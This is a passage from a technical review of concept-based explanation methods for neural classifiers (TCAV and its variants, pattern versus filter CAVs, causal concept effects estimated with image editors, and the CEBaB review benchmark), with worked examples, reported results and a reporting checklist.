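The Gaussian model also suggests two values of α. The first, α* = √(*N*/(*s* − 1))/σ, gives the same expected score as Multi-TCAV with *s* batches but needs only one CAV. The second, α† = √*N*/σ, makes an input's vote equal the probability that its underlying sensitivity is positive, provided every μ was equally plausible beforehand.

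For a neutral input, the variance of the vote is arcsin(κ²/(1 + κ²))/(2π), where κ = ασ/√*N*. This formula gives both variances. κ must be 1/3 to match ten batches, while the calibrated version has κ = 1.

| Score | Variance for one neutral input |
|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.25 |
| Multi-TCAV, ten batches | 0.025 |
| α-TCAV matched to ten batches | 0.016 |
| Calibrated α-TCAV | 0.083 |

The matched version lowers the variance by about 36% in this case. An earlier version of the paper reported a reduction of more than half, but that figure relied on an approximation. None of the four values depends on *N*, because α* and α† become steeper as the estimate improves. With a fixed α, the variance shrinks as *N* grows.

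For a neutral input, the calibrated version has a higher variance than Multi-TCAV because its vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives it a one in ten chance of exceeding 0.9. Calibration also concerns only the sign of the sensitivity, so with enough examples the vote approaches 1 for any positive sensitivity, however small.

Schnoor and colleagues tested these scores on ResNet-50 with three textures (dotted, striped and zigzagged) and 1,000 random images, repeating each setting 50 times. They used the logistic function, which has nearly the same shape as Φ. With α = 1, the variance was 8–13% of Multi-TCAV's, but the scores also moved closer to 0.5. With α = 3, the average scores stayed close to Multi-TCAV's and the variance fell moderately. One estimate took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for Multi-TCAV with 50 batches.

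A very small α gives a score of 0.5 for every concept in every run, so low variance alone doesn't make a score useful. The estimate of σ is also a weak point. In the model, σ describes how much one image's sensitivity varies between runs, but in the texture experiment the researchers estimated it from how much sensitivities varied between images of the class. Variation between images doesn't vanish as *N* grows, so a score computed this way is not necessarily a calibrated probability.

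Schnoor and colleagues conclude that analysts should use all their images for one CAV, which seems to contradict the advice of Wenkmann and Garreau. The advice differs because the scores differ. Repeated runs are useful for borderline inputs when the score counts signs, but less necessary when it uses a smooth vote. Since a smooth score takes almost no compute once the CAV exists, an analyst can calculate it for several values of α. A concept whose score stays far from 0.5 for all of them has a more robust effect than one whose score does so only when α is large.

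### Classifier weights and mean differences

Even a perfectly stable CAV can point in the wrong direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, attribute this to distractors, their term for variation in the activations unrelated to the concept. A linear classifier is trained to best separate the two sets of examples, so it can give weight to units that only help cancel out distractors.

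For example, suppose a layer has two activations. Stripes raise the first by 1 and leave the second unchanged. Both also contain equally strong background noise, with a correlation of 0.8. If the noise is normally distributed, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting the second activation removes some of the noise from the first. The difference between the mean activations with and without stripes is (1, 0), which is how stripes change the activations. If the gradient of the zebra logit for a photograph is (0.5, 1), adding stripes raises the logit by 0.5. But the sensitivity along the classifier's weights is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so TCAV would count stripes as lowering the logit for that photograph.

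Pahde and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter and the mean difference a pattern. In a two-dimensional simulation, they used a model that did not respond to the concept. Sensitivity along the pattern CAV stayed at zero for every noise direction, while sensitivity along the filter CAV changed with the noise direction. Filter CAVs also change when an analyst rescales individual activations, a step researchers often leave out.

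To check the directions in real networks, the researchers made pairs of images that differed only in the concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and generated images of birds with interchangeable parts. They took the change in activations between the two images in a pair as the true direction. Pattern CAVs were closer to this direction than filter CAVs in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. As expected, filter CAVs were better at detecting the concept. High accuracy on held-out examples is therefore evidence that a layer encodes the concept, but it doesn't guarantee that the CAV points in the right direction for TCAV.

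The bird images come from FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset. Pahde and colleagues defined ten classes, each by a single part, such as a certain beak or pair of wings, and chose all other parts at random. A network could classify the birds only by using the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. The researchers averaged the distance between the score and 0.5 over the classes. Pattern CAVs reached the maximum distance, 0.5, in all three networks. Filter CAVs reached it in ResNet18 but not in VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0.

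This test is less strict than it seems. Scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so a CAV would do just as well if its score wrongly implied that the defining part lowers the class's output. The researchers also used the last convolutional layer of each network. When only averaging and a linear step follow that layer, nearly any direction gives a score of 0 or 1, which may explain why every type of CAV succeeded in ResNet18. The comparison with the true directions is stronger evidence for pattern CAVs.

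Further evidence comes from using CAVs to make networks ignore a misleading feature. This method retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the CAV, so the CAV must point in the correct direction. In VGG16, a pixel-attribution method assigned 62% of its relevance to the artificial timestamps before the correction. A pattern CAV reduced this to 26%, and a CAV from a support vector machine only to 55%. The reductions in the other two networks were small, from 30% to 28% and from 55% to 52%.

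Wenkmann and Garreau found that different methods produced very similar CAVs in their experiments, so the choice may not always matter. But a mean difference is easier to compute and has no settings to tune. They cite Schmalwasser and colleagues (2025), who reported an average speed-up of about 46 times over logistic regression with their FastCAV method. FastCAV subtracts the mean of all examples, rather than the mean of the counterexamples, from the mean of the concept examples. The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, so the result is a shorter vector in the same direction as the pattern CAV. After scaling to length 1, the two are identical and give the same TCAV score.

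### Layers, related concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues examined three further properties of CAVs that can lead to misleading explanations.

The first concerns layers. They call two CAVs consistent if adding one to an earlier layer's activations has exactly the same effect, for every input, as adding the other to a later layer's activations. This is generally impossible when the layers between them are non-linear. For example, many networks set negative values to zero. Raising a value from 3 to 4 before this step raises the result by 1, but raising it from −2 to −1 changes nothing. No single vector in the later layer can reproduce both effects. The contradictory scores described in the previous section therefore need not come from a faulty CAV. A report should include the results for every layer tested, since someone who publishes only one can choose the most convenient.

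The second property is entanglement. A CAV for "striped" is entangled with "red" if its dot product is larger with images that contain red than with images that don't. The TCAV score for stripes then includes some of the network's response to red. An analyst can detect this by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of CAVs and checking whether the similarities fit the concepts' meanings. A high similarity between "striped" and "zigzagged" may be reasonable, but one between "striped" and "red" suggests that too many of the example photographs are red. CAVs for opposite concepts should not be among the most similar, but they were in the melanoma study described earlier.

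Third, a CAV can depend on position. In an intermediate layer of an image network, the activations encode where things are. If most of the example photographs show stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues confirmed this dependence using Elements, a synthetic dataset in which they controlled the colour, shape, texture and position of every object. The remedy is to display how strongly the CAV weights each position and, if the pattern is uneven, to collect examples with the concept in other places.

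An analyst can also test whether the network treats stripes the same way wherever they appear, by training one CAV on stripes on the left and another on stripes on the right.

These checks are not yet routine. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed computer-vision research that used CAVs, including work on skin and breast cancer, and listed nine papers that could have benefited from a test for entanglement and eight from a test for position.

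### The source of the examples

Which collection the examples come from can matter as much as how many there are. As Wenkmann and Garreau report, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) found that CAVs for the same concept could have low cosine similarity when trained on different collections. Unlike the variation between runs, this difference would remain even with unlimited examples. For example, one collection might show stripes mainly on clothes and another mainly on animals, and each would give a stable but different direction.

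The most direct test is to repeat the analysis with a second, independently collected set of photographs. If the score changes from 0.9 to 0.4, neither number describes the network's response to stripes in general. The photographs should also resemble the images the network will run on. A CAV from magazine photographs may be a poor guide to how a network responds to wildlife camera pictures.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also noted that some concepts are hard to learn, sometimes harder than the classes they are meant to explain. If a classifier can barely detect a concept in a layer, the classifier's weights mostly reflect accidental features of the examples, so a low TCAV score is not evidence that the network ignores the concept. Analysts should report such concepts as untested rather than unimportant.

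### Concepts that don't fit a straight line

TCAV assumes linearity in two ways. It represents the concept as one direction, and it measures only the effect of an infinitely small step in that direction.

RCAV, a variant published in 2021, addresses the small step by moving the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and measuring how much the network's output changes. This helps when the logit has stopped rising, as in the previous section's example. Suppose the zebra logit is five times the amount of stripes until that amount reaches 1, and constant after that. For a photograph with an amount of 2, a step of −1.5 would lower the logit from 5 to 2.5 and reveal the effect TCAV misses.

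The choice of step size then also affects the result. A step of −0.5 in the same example would find nothing, and a very long step could produce activations that no real image would cause. Nicolson and colleagues scaled their steps to the average length of the activation vectors in each layer, which makes steps in different layers comparable. An analyst who uses finite steps should try several sizes in both directions.

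In 2022, Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced concept activation regions, which represent a concept by a region of activation space instead of a single direction. Images with horizontal and vertical stripes, for instance, might form two clusters with the images without stripes between them. No flat boundary can then separate the striped images from the rest, and the difference between the two groups' means may be close to zero. Crabbé and van der Schaar use a support vector machine with a kernel, which can draw a curved boundary around both clusters. Their score, T-CAR, is the fraction of a class's inputs whose activations lie inside the concept's region.

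T-CAR depends on a layer's activations but, unlike TCAV, not on the later layers that turn them into a prediction, so it mainly measures how often the class and the concept occur together. If nearly every zebra photograph shows dry grass and the layer encodes grass, the T-CAR score of grass for "zebra" will be close to 1. The score would stay the same even if someone changed the later layers so that grass had no effect on the zebra logit.

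T-CAR may look more reliable than TCAV in repeated runs, but its score is weaker evidence of influence. Wenkmann and Garreau computed both scores for the network that predicts income. In one layer, the standard deviation of the T-CAR score for "male" levelled off at about 0.07, compared with 0.31 for TCAV with a linear support vector machine. T-CAR is also slower. Its computing time grew with the square of the number of counterexamples, while the time for ordinary CAVs grew in proportion to that number.

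### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who wants a particular result can exploit the score's dependence on examples, and a small change in the counterexamples can be enough. Suppose the CAV is the mean activation of the concept examples minus that of the counterexamples. If the photographs of stripes average (2, 1) and an honest set of counterexamples averages (1, 1), the CAV is (1, 0). If the gradient of the zebra logit is (1, −2) for every photograph, the sensitivity is 1 and the TCAV score is 1. With the same network and photographs of stripes, switching to counterexamples that average (1, 0) changes the CAV to (1, 1), the sensitivity to −1 and the score to 0.

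A manipulator could do this by choosing ordinary photographs, which would be hard to notice in a published example set, or by altering the examples' pixels. Schnoor and colleagues had replaced the sign with a smooth function in an earlier study of adversarial attacks on TCAV. A smooth score also helps an attacker, because its gradient shows how to change the examples to move the score in the desired direction.

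A significance test offers little protection against a manipulated set of examples, which can produce the same false result in every run. It is safer to fix the rules for choosing examples before computing any scores and to publish both sets of images. If the result has serious consequences, such as the approval of a medical device, an independent team should repeat the analysis with its own examples.

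### A checklist for reporting a TCAV score

A reader can judge a TCAV score more easily if the report includes the following:

- The network, every layer tested and the score in each, with a note on whether only linear steps follow the layer.
- The source and number of the concept examples and counterexamples, and preferably the images.
- The method used to compute the CAV, any rescaling of the activations and the accuracy on held-out examples.
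- The number of runs, the number of counterexamples per run and whether the concept examples also changed.
- The average score and its standard deviation across runs, next to the result of the significance test and the number of concepts tested.
- The distribution of the sensitivities, so that readers can see their size and how many are close to zero.
- The scores of random directions and of arbitrary sets of images treated as concepts.
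- The similarity between the CAV and those of related concepts, and for images, its weight at each position.
- The score from a second, independently collected set of concept examples.
- For a smooth score, the value of α, the scaling of the sensitivities and the method used to estimate σ. For a finite step, its size and direction.

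## Measuring a concept's causal effect with CaCE

A TCAV score depends on whatever the example photographs have in common, because those photographs determine the CAV's direction. The causal concept effect (CaCE), which Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead compares the classifier's output for an input that has the concept with its output for the same input without the concept.

### Observing a concept and intervening on it

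Suppose photographs with dry grass show zebras more often than other photographs do, because grass and zebras occur together in the savannah. If we observe grass by selecting only the photographs that contain it, the share with zebras will be higher than in the full set. Painting grass into every photograph is an intervention, and it leaves the number of zebras unchanged.

The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, expresses this difference. E[*f* | grass = 1] is the average output over the photographs that happen to contain grass. E[*f* | do(grass = 1)] is the average output over all the photographs after someone puts grass into each one.

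The do operator is defined within a structural causal model, which lists a system's variables and gives each one a rule for computing it from its causes and from background factors. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) defines an intervention as setting a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what its rule would have produced. In the model that Goyal and colleagues use, one rule produces the concepts, such as zebra, grass and time of day, and a second rule turns them into an image, which is all the classifier receives. The intervention do(grass = 1) sets grass to 1, keeps the values of the other concepts and produces the image again.

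### CaCE and ConExp

For a concept *C* that is either present or absent, the definition is:

CaCE = E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0)]

Here *I* is an image and *f*(*I*) is the classifier's output, usually the probability of one class. When the output is a probability, CaCE lies between −1 and 1, and a concept with no average effect scores 0. In a drug trial, statisticians would call the same quantity the average treatment effect.

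Goyal and colleagues compare it with ConExp, which has the same form but no intervention:

ConExp = E[*f*(*I*) | *C* = 1] − E[*f*(*I*) | *C* = 0]

Suppose 50 of 100 photographs show a zebra, and grass appears in 40 of those and in 10 of the others. The network gives a zebra probability of 0.9 to every photograph with a zebra and 0.1 to every other one, regardless of grass. The 50 photographs with grass have an average output of (40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1)/50 = 0.74, and those without grass average 0.26, so ConExp is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. Adding or removing grass changes none of the outputs, so CaCE is 0.

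A concept such as colour can have more than two values. In that case the analyst compares the output for an image's actual colour with the output for each of the other colours and averages the differences. With 13 colours there are 12 comparisons, so the sum should be divided by 12. (The published formula divides by 13.)

### Changing one concept alone

The definition assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues point out that this can fail when concepts exclude each other. If "striped coat" and "plain coat" are separate concepts, changing a plain coat to a striped one changes both. The analyst can avoid this by treating them as two values of one concept.

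When one concept causes another, the measured effect of the first depends on whether the intervention also changes the second. In Pan and Bareinboim's example, age turns hair grey. An intervention on age that lets the hair turn grey measures the total effect of age on the classifier. If the intervention holds hair colour fixed, as in Goyal and colleagues' model, it leaves out the part of the effect that comes through hair colour. Both quantities are legitimate, but they can differ greatly for a classifier that relies mainly on hair colour.

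In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built an editor that can add fluid around the lungs (an effusion) and either keep the patient's position or let it change as well. Fluid and position are related because patients with a lot of fluid are less mobile, so hospitals more often X-ray them lying down. Anyone who reports a CaCE should state which other concepts the edit held fixed.

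The measured effect can also depend on how the edit looks. Pasting the same picture of a car into every street scene is a different intervention from adding cars that fit each scene, and a classifier may respond to the two differently.

### Three ways to compute CaCE

Statisticians often deal with confounding by comparing cases with the same values of the confounding variables. Goyal and colleagues considered this unreliable for photographs, because nobody can list everything that affects both a concept and the rest of the image. They instead edited the images in one of three ways.

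The first is an exact edit, which is possible when the researchers control how the images are generated. If a program draws a red bar, it can draw the same bar again in green. The average difference between the classifier's outputs for such pairs is the true CaCE.

The other two use a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder turns a code back into an image. Both also receive the concept and class labels, so the code should only need to hold other information, such as the object's position.

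- Dec-CaCE uses the decoder alone. It draws a random code and decodes it twice with the same class label, once with the concept switched on and once with it switched off. The score is the average difference in output over many such pairs.
- EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image. It encodes the image, flips the concept label and decodes the result, then compares the classifier's outputs for the original and the generated image.

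EncDec-CaCE can explain a single image or a chosen group, such as the images that the classifier gets wrong. In one example, a classifier gave a woman wearing glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman. The probability was 0.40 for the generated version without glasses, so the glasses had an effect of 0.48. But EncDec-CaCE compares a real image with a generated one, so if the decoder blurs the face, the classifier's response to the blur becomes part of the effect. Dec-CaCE compares two generated images, which are likely to share such flaws.

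### Experiments with a known effect

Goyal and colleagues tested the estimators on three datasets they could edit exactly. The first consisted of the red and green bars described earlier, and the second of coloured handwritten digits. For the third, they pasted an object cut out of another photograph onto pictures of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. They chose these two classes because networks easily confuse them. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the networks learned to ignore the object.

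The table covers the bars and the pasted objects. Each row is for a network trained on data with a different imbalance. The first column gives the percentage of images in each class that have the concept.

| Data | True CaCE | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% red | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% red | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
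| Bars, 98% and 2% red | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% red | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bathroom and shower, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Bathroom and shower, 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Bathroom and shower, 95% and 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| Bathroom and shower, 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.291 | 0.49 | 0.944 |

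Dec-CaCE is within about 0.06 of the true effect in every row. ConExp is always too high, and for the bars it mostly reflects the colour imbalance in the data. A perfect classifier that ignored colour would have a ConExp of 0.20 with the 60/40 imbalance and 0.98 with the 99/1 imbalance, assuming classes of equal size and the same imbalance in the test images. The measured values were 0.21 and 1.00. The second network does rely on colour, but its ConExp would have been almost the same if it had ignored colour.

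EncDec-CaCE falls well short of the true effect in several rows. It finds about half of the effect in both 99/1 datasets, and only 0.04 of the true 0.39 for the bars with 99% and 50% red. The code probably still contains information about the original colour, so the decoder only partly changes the colour. Xing and colleagues found this kind of leak in a more recent generator. From the codes of real X-rays, a linear classifier could tell the view from which the patient was imaged with an AUC of 0.967, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a leak doesn't always spoil the edit, because the full version of their editor still changed the view in over 99% of cases.

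The autoencoder estimates were more accurate for the coloured digits. Each digit had its own typical colour, and the researchers varied how closely the images kept to it. They measured the average change in probability per class, which can't exceed 0.2 for ten digits, because at most all the probability moves from one class to another. With the strongest link between digit and colour, the true effect was 0.094, Dec-CaCE was 0.097, EncDec-CaCE was 0.099 and ConExp was 0.154. With the weakest link, the values were 0.058, 0.061, 0.062 and 0.118, in the same order. Even for such simple images, a convolutional autoencoder came 8–49% closer to the true effect than one with only fully connected layers.

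### Blonde hair in photographs of faces

Goyal and colleagues also trained networks to classify photographs of celebrities as women or men, with blonde hair as the concept. They could not make exact edits to these photographs, so their reference was StarGAN, a separate generator known for changing hair colour realistically.

| Blonde women and blonde men | StarGAN | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
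|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.05 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 | 1 |
| 98% and 2% | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.44 | 0.706 | 1 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.642 | 0.978 |
| 99% and 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 | 0.953 |

EncDec-CaCE now matches the reference to within 0.01. But the researchers computed the reference with the same EncDec procedure, using StarGAN to edit the same test photographs, so the match shows only that the two generators give similar estimates. If both generators changed make-up along with hair colour, the estimates would match but both be wrong.

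### Comparing CaCE with TCAV

The TCAV and CaCE scores in the tables are on different scales. CaCE measures a change in probability, and its neutral value is 0. TCAV is the fraction of inputs with a positive sensitivity, and its neutral value is 0.5. Goyal and colleagues describe the tables as showing that TCAV overestimates the effect, but a TCAV score of 1.00 is compatible with a CaCE of 0.58, since a concept can raise the classifier's output for every image by a moderate amount. They also report a TCAV score of zero for colour when the bars were balanced and take it to mean that colour was unimportant. On the usual scale, a score of zero would suggest a negative influence or sensitivities of exactly zero.

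The comparison still shows whether the scores rank networks correctly and whether they detect when a concept has no effect. In the bathroom and shower data, TCAV and ConExp both rank the four networks in the same order as the true effect. This order is easy to get right here, because networks trained on more strongly imbalanced data also tended to rely more on the concept. TCAV gave misleadingly high scores to networks that were trained on imbalanced data but did not rely on the concept. For the bars with a 60/40 imbalance, colour had no effect, but the TCAV score was 0.76, well above neutral. In the earlier 90/10 experiment, the network also did not use colour, but its TCAV score was 1.0, higher than the 0.96 for a network with a true effect of 0.39.

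### Two diagnostic tests

An analyst usually doesn't know the true effect, so Goyal and colleagues propose two tests of the generator. The first uses the class label itself as the concept, since turning a 3 into a 7 should strongly change the output of any accurate digit classifier. On the coloured digits, the average effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. The second test uses a concept that can't have an effect. The researchers gave each digit image a dummy label at random with a probability of 0.5, and the label's estimated effect was 0.003.

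A generator that fails either test is probably giving seriously wrong estimates. Passing both is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. The dummy label is independent of everything else in the images, so, unlike with blonde hair, there are no correlated features for the generator to change along with it. A stricter test would use a concept that is correlated with the class but that the network is known to ignore, like colour in the 90/10 bars.

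### Newer generators and image editors

The autoencoders of 2019 worked on small or simple images. Researchers now mostly use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, and related models that follow written instructions such as "make the fur darker". The definition of the effect has changed little. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), for example, estimates CaCE as Goyal and colleagues defined it, by regenerating the input video. Since the edits don't depend on the detector, researchers can compare several detectors on the same set of edited videos.

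*Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) uses a text-guided editor to change a property of one photograph in small steps. The score is the average absolute change in the classifier's output per step. With only two steps, it equals the absolute effect of the concept on that image. More steps can reveal effects that comparing the end points would miss. For example, if the editor turns someone's brown hair grey and then white, an age classifier might predict a higher age and then a lower one, because some young people dye their hair white.

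The researchers trained one network on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on the reverse. When they gradually darkened a dog's fur, the predictions of both biased networks flipped, while the unbiased network kept predicting "dog". The scores hardly differed, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one, so for this photograph the curve of outputs was more informative than the score. Changing the background's brightness gave scores of 0.0006 or less, but these were still statistically significant.

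An editor isn't always necessary. To test skin-cancer classifiers, Penzel and Denzler pasted coloured patches onto ten melanoma photographs, using five different patches for each. Such patches occur mainly in photographs of harmless moles. A biased ResNet18, trained on data in which half of the moles had patches, scored 0.0053, while a ResNet18 trained without patches scored 0.0006. The biased network began to classify the melanomas as harmless.

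Xing and colleagues applied their X-ray editor to networks that detect effusions. They trained networks at ten levels of bias, with effusions occurring more and more often in X-rays of standing patients. They changed the view in every test image and counted how many predictions changed. The share rose from 11% at the lowest level to 47% at the highest. As a control, they flipped, shifted or slightly recoloured the images, and the effect of these edits stayed flat across the levels. On real images with the same bias, the networks' AUC remained between 0.72 and 0.84, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed what the networks relied on.

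Even at the lowest level, the data weren't quite balanced, with effusions in 18% of the standing views and 10% of the lying ones. The 11% may therefore include some real reliance on the view as well as errors by the editor. Counting changed predictions also differs from measuring CaCE. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel out, and changes that don't cross the decision threshold aren't counted.

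All these methods need someone to name the concept first. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave this task to a language-model agent. The agent proposes an attribute, tests it by generating and editing images, and revises its hypothesis if the results don't fit. It found that CLIP, a widely used image and text model, recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. But its final check compares separately generated images with and without the attribute. Pictures of teachers inside and outside classrooms may also differ in clothing or age, so the comparison resembles ConExp on generated images more than CaCE. The method is useful for finding candidate concepts, which paired edits can then test.

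### Errors of the editor

Pan and Bareinboim proved that images and their labels don't determine what an image would look like after an intervention, even when we know which concepts cause which. In their example, most of the older people in a dataset are men, so an editor used to make a woman look older may also make her look male. The estimated effect of age then includes an effect of gender, which is the kind of confounding CaCE was meant to avoid.

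An edit can also fail to change the concept. If an editor succeeds in two thirds of the images and leaves the rest untouched, a true effect of 0.6 will appear as 0.4. Interpreting the result therefore requires the success rate, which is hard to measure. Xing and colleagues used six independently trained classifiers to check whether their editor had added or removed an effusion. For the same images, the measured success rate ranged from 32% to 47% depending on the classifier. The six classifiers ranked the editing methods very similarly, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

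Other checks look at what the edit left unchanged. Xing and colleagues check that the editor returns the same image when asked for no change, and that making a change and then reversing it restores the original. *SafetyPairs* (2025) notes that the editor FLUX Kontext doesn't always follow instructions, so it uses a second model to answer roughly five yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which uses the newer editors FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, marks the region of the intended edit and requires enough change inside it and little outside it. This works for an object such as a hat, but less well for the lighting of a whole scene.

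Discarding failed edits limits the average to images that the editor could handle, and these may be the ones in which the concept is large and clearly visible. It is safer to report the result with and without the discarded images.

### Pigmentation in melanoma classifiers

The melanoma study by Rahman and colleagues is probably the most thorough recent test of this approach on image classifiers. They used a diffusion model that generates skin images from seven values, one for each feature on a melanoma checklist. To edit an image, they changed one value from 0 to 1, kept the other values and the starting noise fixed, and recorded the change in the melanoma logit. This editing identified the target of all 16 control networks.

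Changing one value often altered several features. Raising the pigmentation value increased a separate network's reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and its reading for a blue-whitish veil by 7.2. The researchers therefore attribute the response to the whole edit, not just to pigmentation. A later regression suggested that the veil accounted for only 3–18% of the response, although all the measured changes together explained less than a third of its variance. Editing the blood-vessel value barely changed the melanoma logit on average, apparently because the edit's effects on other features offset part of the response to the vessels.

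The pigmentation edit raised the logit in all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset, by 3.12 on average, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 23. It also raised the logit in all six classifiers trained on another dataset, by 4.01 on average. The effect of regression structures differed more between the datasets, averaging 2.17 in the first six classifiers but 0.53 in those trained on the other dataset.

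To find out how large an effect could be in a classifier that had learned nothing about melanoma, Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels. Eleven of them also responded most strongly to pigmentation, and 13% of the significance tests on them were positive, so neither a high rank nor a small p-value was good evidence. The size of the effect was more useful. Relative to the spread of each network's logits, pigmentation's average effect was 1.01 in the six original melanoma classifiers and 0.23 in those trained on shuffled labels.

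In one of the study's early tests, the supposedly known answer was probably wrong. The control network was meant to detect the blue-whitish veil, but the veil is rare, and the images with high and low veil values differed more in their blood vessels than in the veil. The editing method failed the test because it reported a strong response to blood vessels, although the network had probably learned to detect them. TCAV passed because its example images came from the same confounded labels. The researchers then built the 16 matched controls described earlier.

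### What an average effect leaves out

Opposite effects can cancel out in the average, and the simplest remedy is to show the distribution of the individual effects. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for text classifiers, formally defines these effects as individual causal concept effects. Averaging their absolute values, as Penzel and Denzler's score does, also prevents cancellation, but then the editor's random errors no longer cancel out either. For example, if editing an irrelevant concept randomly shifts the output up or down by 0.05, the concept's CaCE is close to 0, but its average absolute effect is 0.05. An average absolute effect therefore needs to be compared with that of edits that should have no effect.

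CaCE also depends on which images the average includes. Suppose that stripes add 2 to the zebra logit of a two-class network. An image with a logit of 0 goes from a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, a change of 0.38. An image with a logit of 4 goes from 0.982 to 0.998, a change of less than 0.02. The same network can have a large CaCE on ambiguous photographs and a very small one on clear photographs of zebras. Reporting the effect in logits avoids this problem, but it doesn't help when the effect of stripes differs in logits too, for instance because a visible mane in some images is already enough for the network to predict "zebra".

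The standard error of the average is easy to calculate from the paired differences. With 400 images and a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 0.01. But this applies to only one trained network and one editor. In Rahman and colleagues' study, retraining a classifier with a different random seed changed the pigmentation effect by about as much as the margin of error for a single network.

CaCE treats the network as a black box. It can show that removing stripes lowers the zebra probability, but not which layer detects them or whether the network responds to the texture or to the contrast at the stripes' edges. Repairing the network by changing its activations requires methods with access to its internals. However, Penzel and Denzler point out that editing the input has an advantage for testing whether a network uses a concept at all. An edited image can show that a concept has no effect even if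 the network never learned to represent it, whereas intervening on activations requires such a representation.

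## Checking causal effect estimates against edited text

Estimating a causal effect on photographs usually requires an image generator, whose errors become part of the estimate. Text is easier to edit. A person can rewrite "The soup was wonderful, but the waiter ignored us" so that the service is good and the soup stays the same. Running a classifier on both versions shows how much the change in service affected its output for that review. Researchers can then apply an explanation method to the original review alone and compare its estimate with the effect they observed.

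### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

*CEBaB* starts from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. It covers four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise), each labelled positive, negative or, if the review doesn't reveal it, unknown. Crowdworkers edited the reviews to meet a given goal, such as making the service positive or hiding what it was like, and tried to leave everything else unchanged. The originals and edited versions total 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating of one to five stars. Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original and differ in the label of one aspect.

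Changing the description of the food from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. The researchers also trained BERT, a common language model, to predict the rating. The same edits changed its predictions by 1.90 stars for food, 1.42 for service, 1.27 for ambiance and 0.75 for noise, so it seems to have relied more on service and ambiance than the human raters did.

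### The effect on a single review

These figures are averages, like the CaCE of the previous section. The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) is the effect for one text. In theory, it compares the actual review with the one that the same person would have written about the same visit if only the service had been different. Nobody can observe that second review, so the edited text *x*′ takes its place:

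ICaCE = *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)

Here *f* gives the probability of every class, so ICaCE is a list of changes, one per class. The following probabilities for the soup review are invented.

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Edited review, with good service | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Observed effect (ICaCE) | −0.20 | −0.30 | +0.50 |
| Estimate by explainer A | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
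| Estimate by explainer B | +0.20 | +0.30 | −0.50 |

An explainer's error (ICaCE-Error) is the average distance between its estimate and the observed effect over all edit pairs. *CEBaB* uses three distances. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is 0.37 for explainer A and 1.23 for explainer B. The cosine distance compares only directions and runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for the opposite one. It is 0.01 for A, whose estimate has nearly the right direction, and 2 for B, whose estimate points the opposite way. The norm difference compares only sizes. It is 0.37 for A, which underestimates the effect, and 0 for B, which gets the size exactly right.

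An explainer that always predicts zero effect would have an L2 distance of 0.62 here, half that of B. An explainer can therefore have a moderate L2 error without detecting any effect.

### How the explainers did

The researchers compared seven methods. ConExp, TCAV and ConceptSHAP are familiar from earlier sections. The other four work as follows:

- Approx looks for another customer's review whose predicted aspect labels match those of the desired edit, and uses the classifier's output for that review.
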